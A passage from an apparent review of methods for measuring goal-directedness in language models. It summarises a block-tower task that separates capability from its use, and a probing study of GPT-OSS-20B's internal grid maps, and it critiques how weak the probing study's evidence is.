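In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool as often as it liked. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but builds towers averaging 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so its score is 0.75. Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by testing it separately on the parts of the task. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. This approach answers the objection about skill, but it takes the goal as given, so it cannot show which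 goals a system has.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to take beliefs into account in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids presented as text, then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The network identified up to about three quarters of the cells correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the reconstructed map. They infer that many of these mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

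Unlike MEG, this approach allows for false beliefs, but the evidence for it is still weak. With only four possible moves, a move that is wrong on one map will often be right on another by chance. The reconstructed maps also explained the model's moves less well than the real grid did, as 82.5% of moves were optimal on the maps and about 87% on the grid. The maps did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also gives each move more chances to count as right. When they altered the activations at single layers, the model's choices did not change, so they could not show that it was using the reconstructed map.
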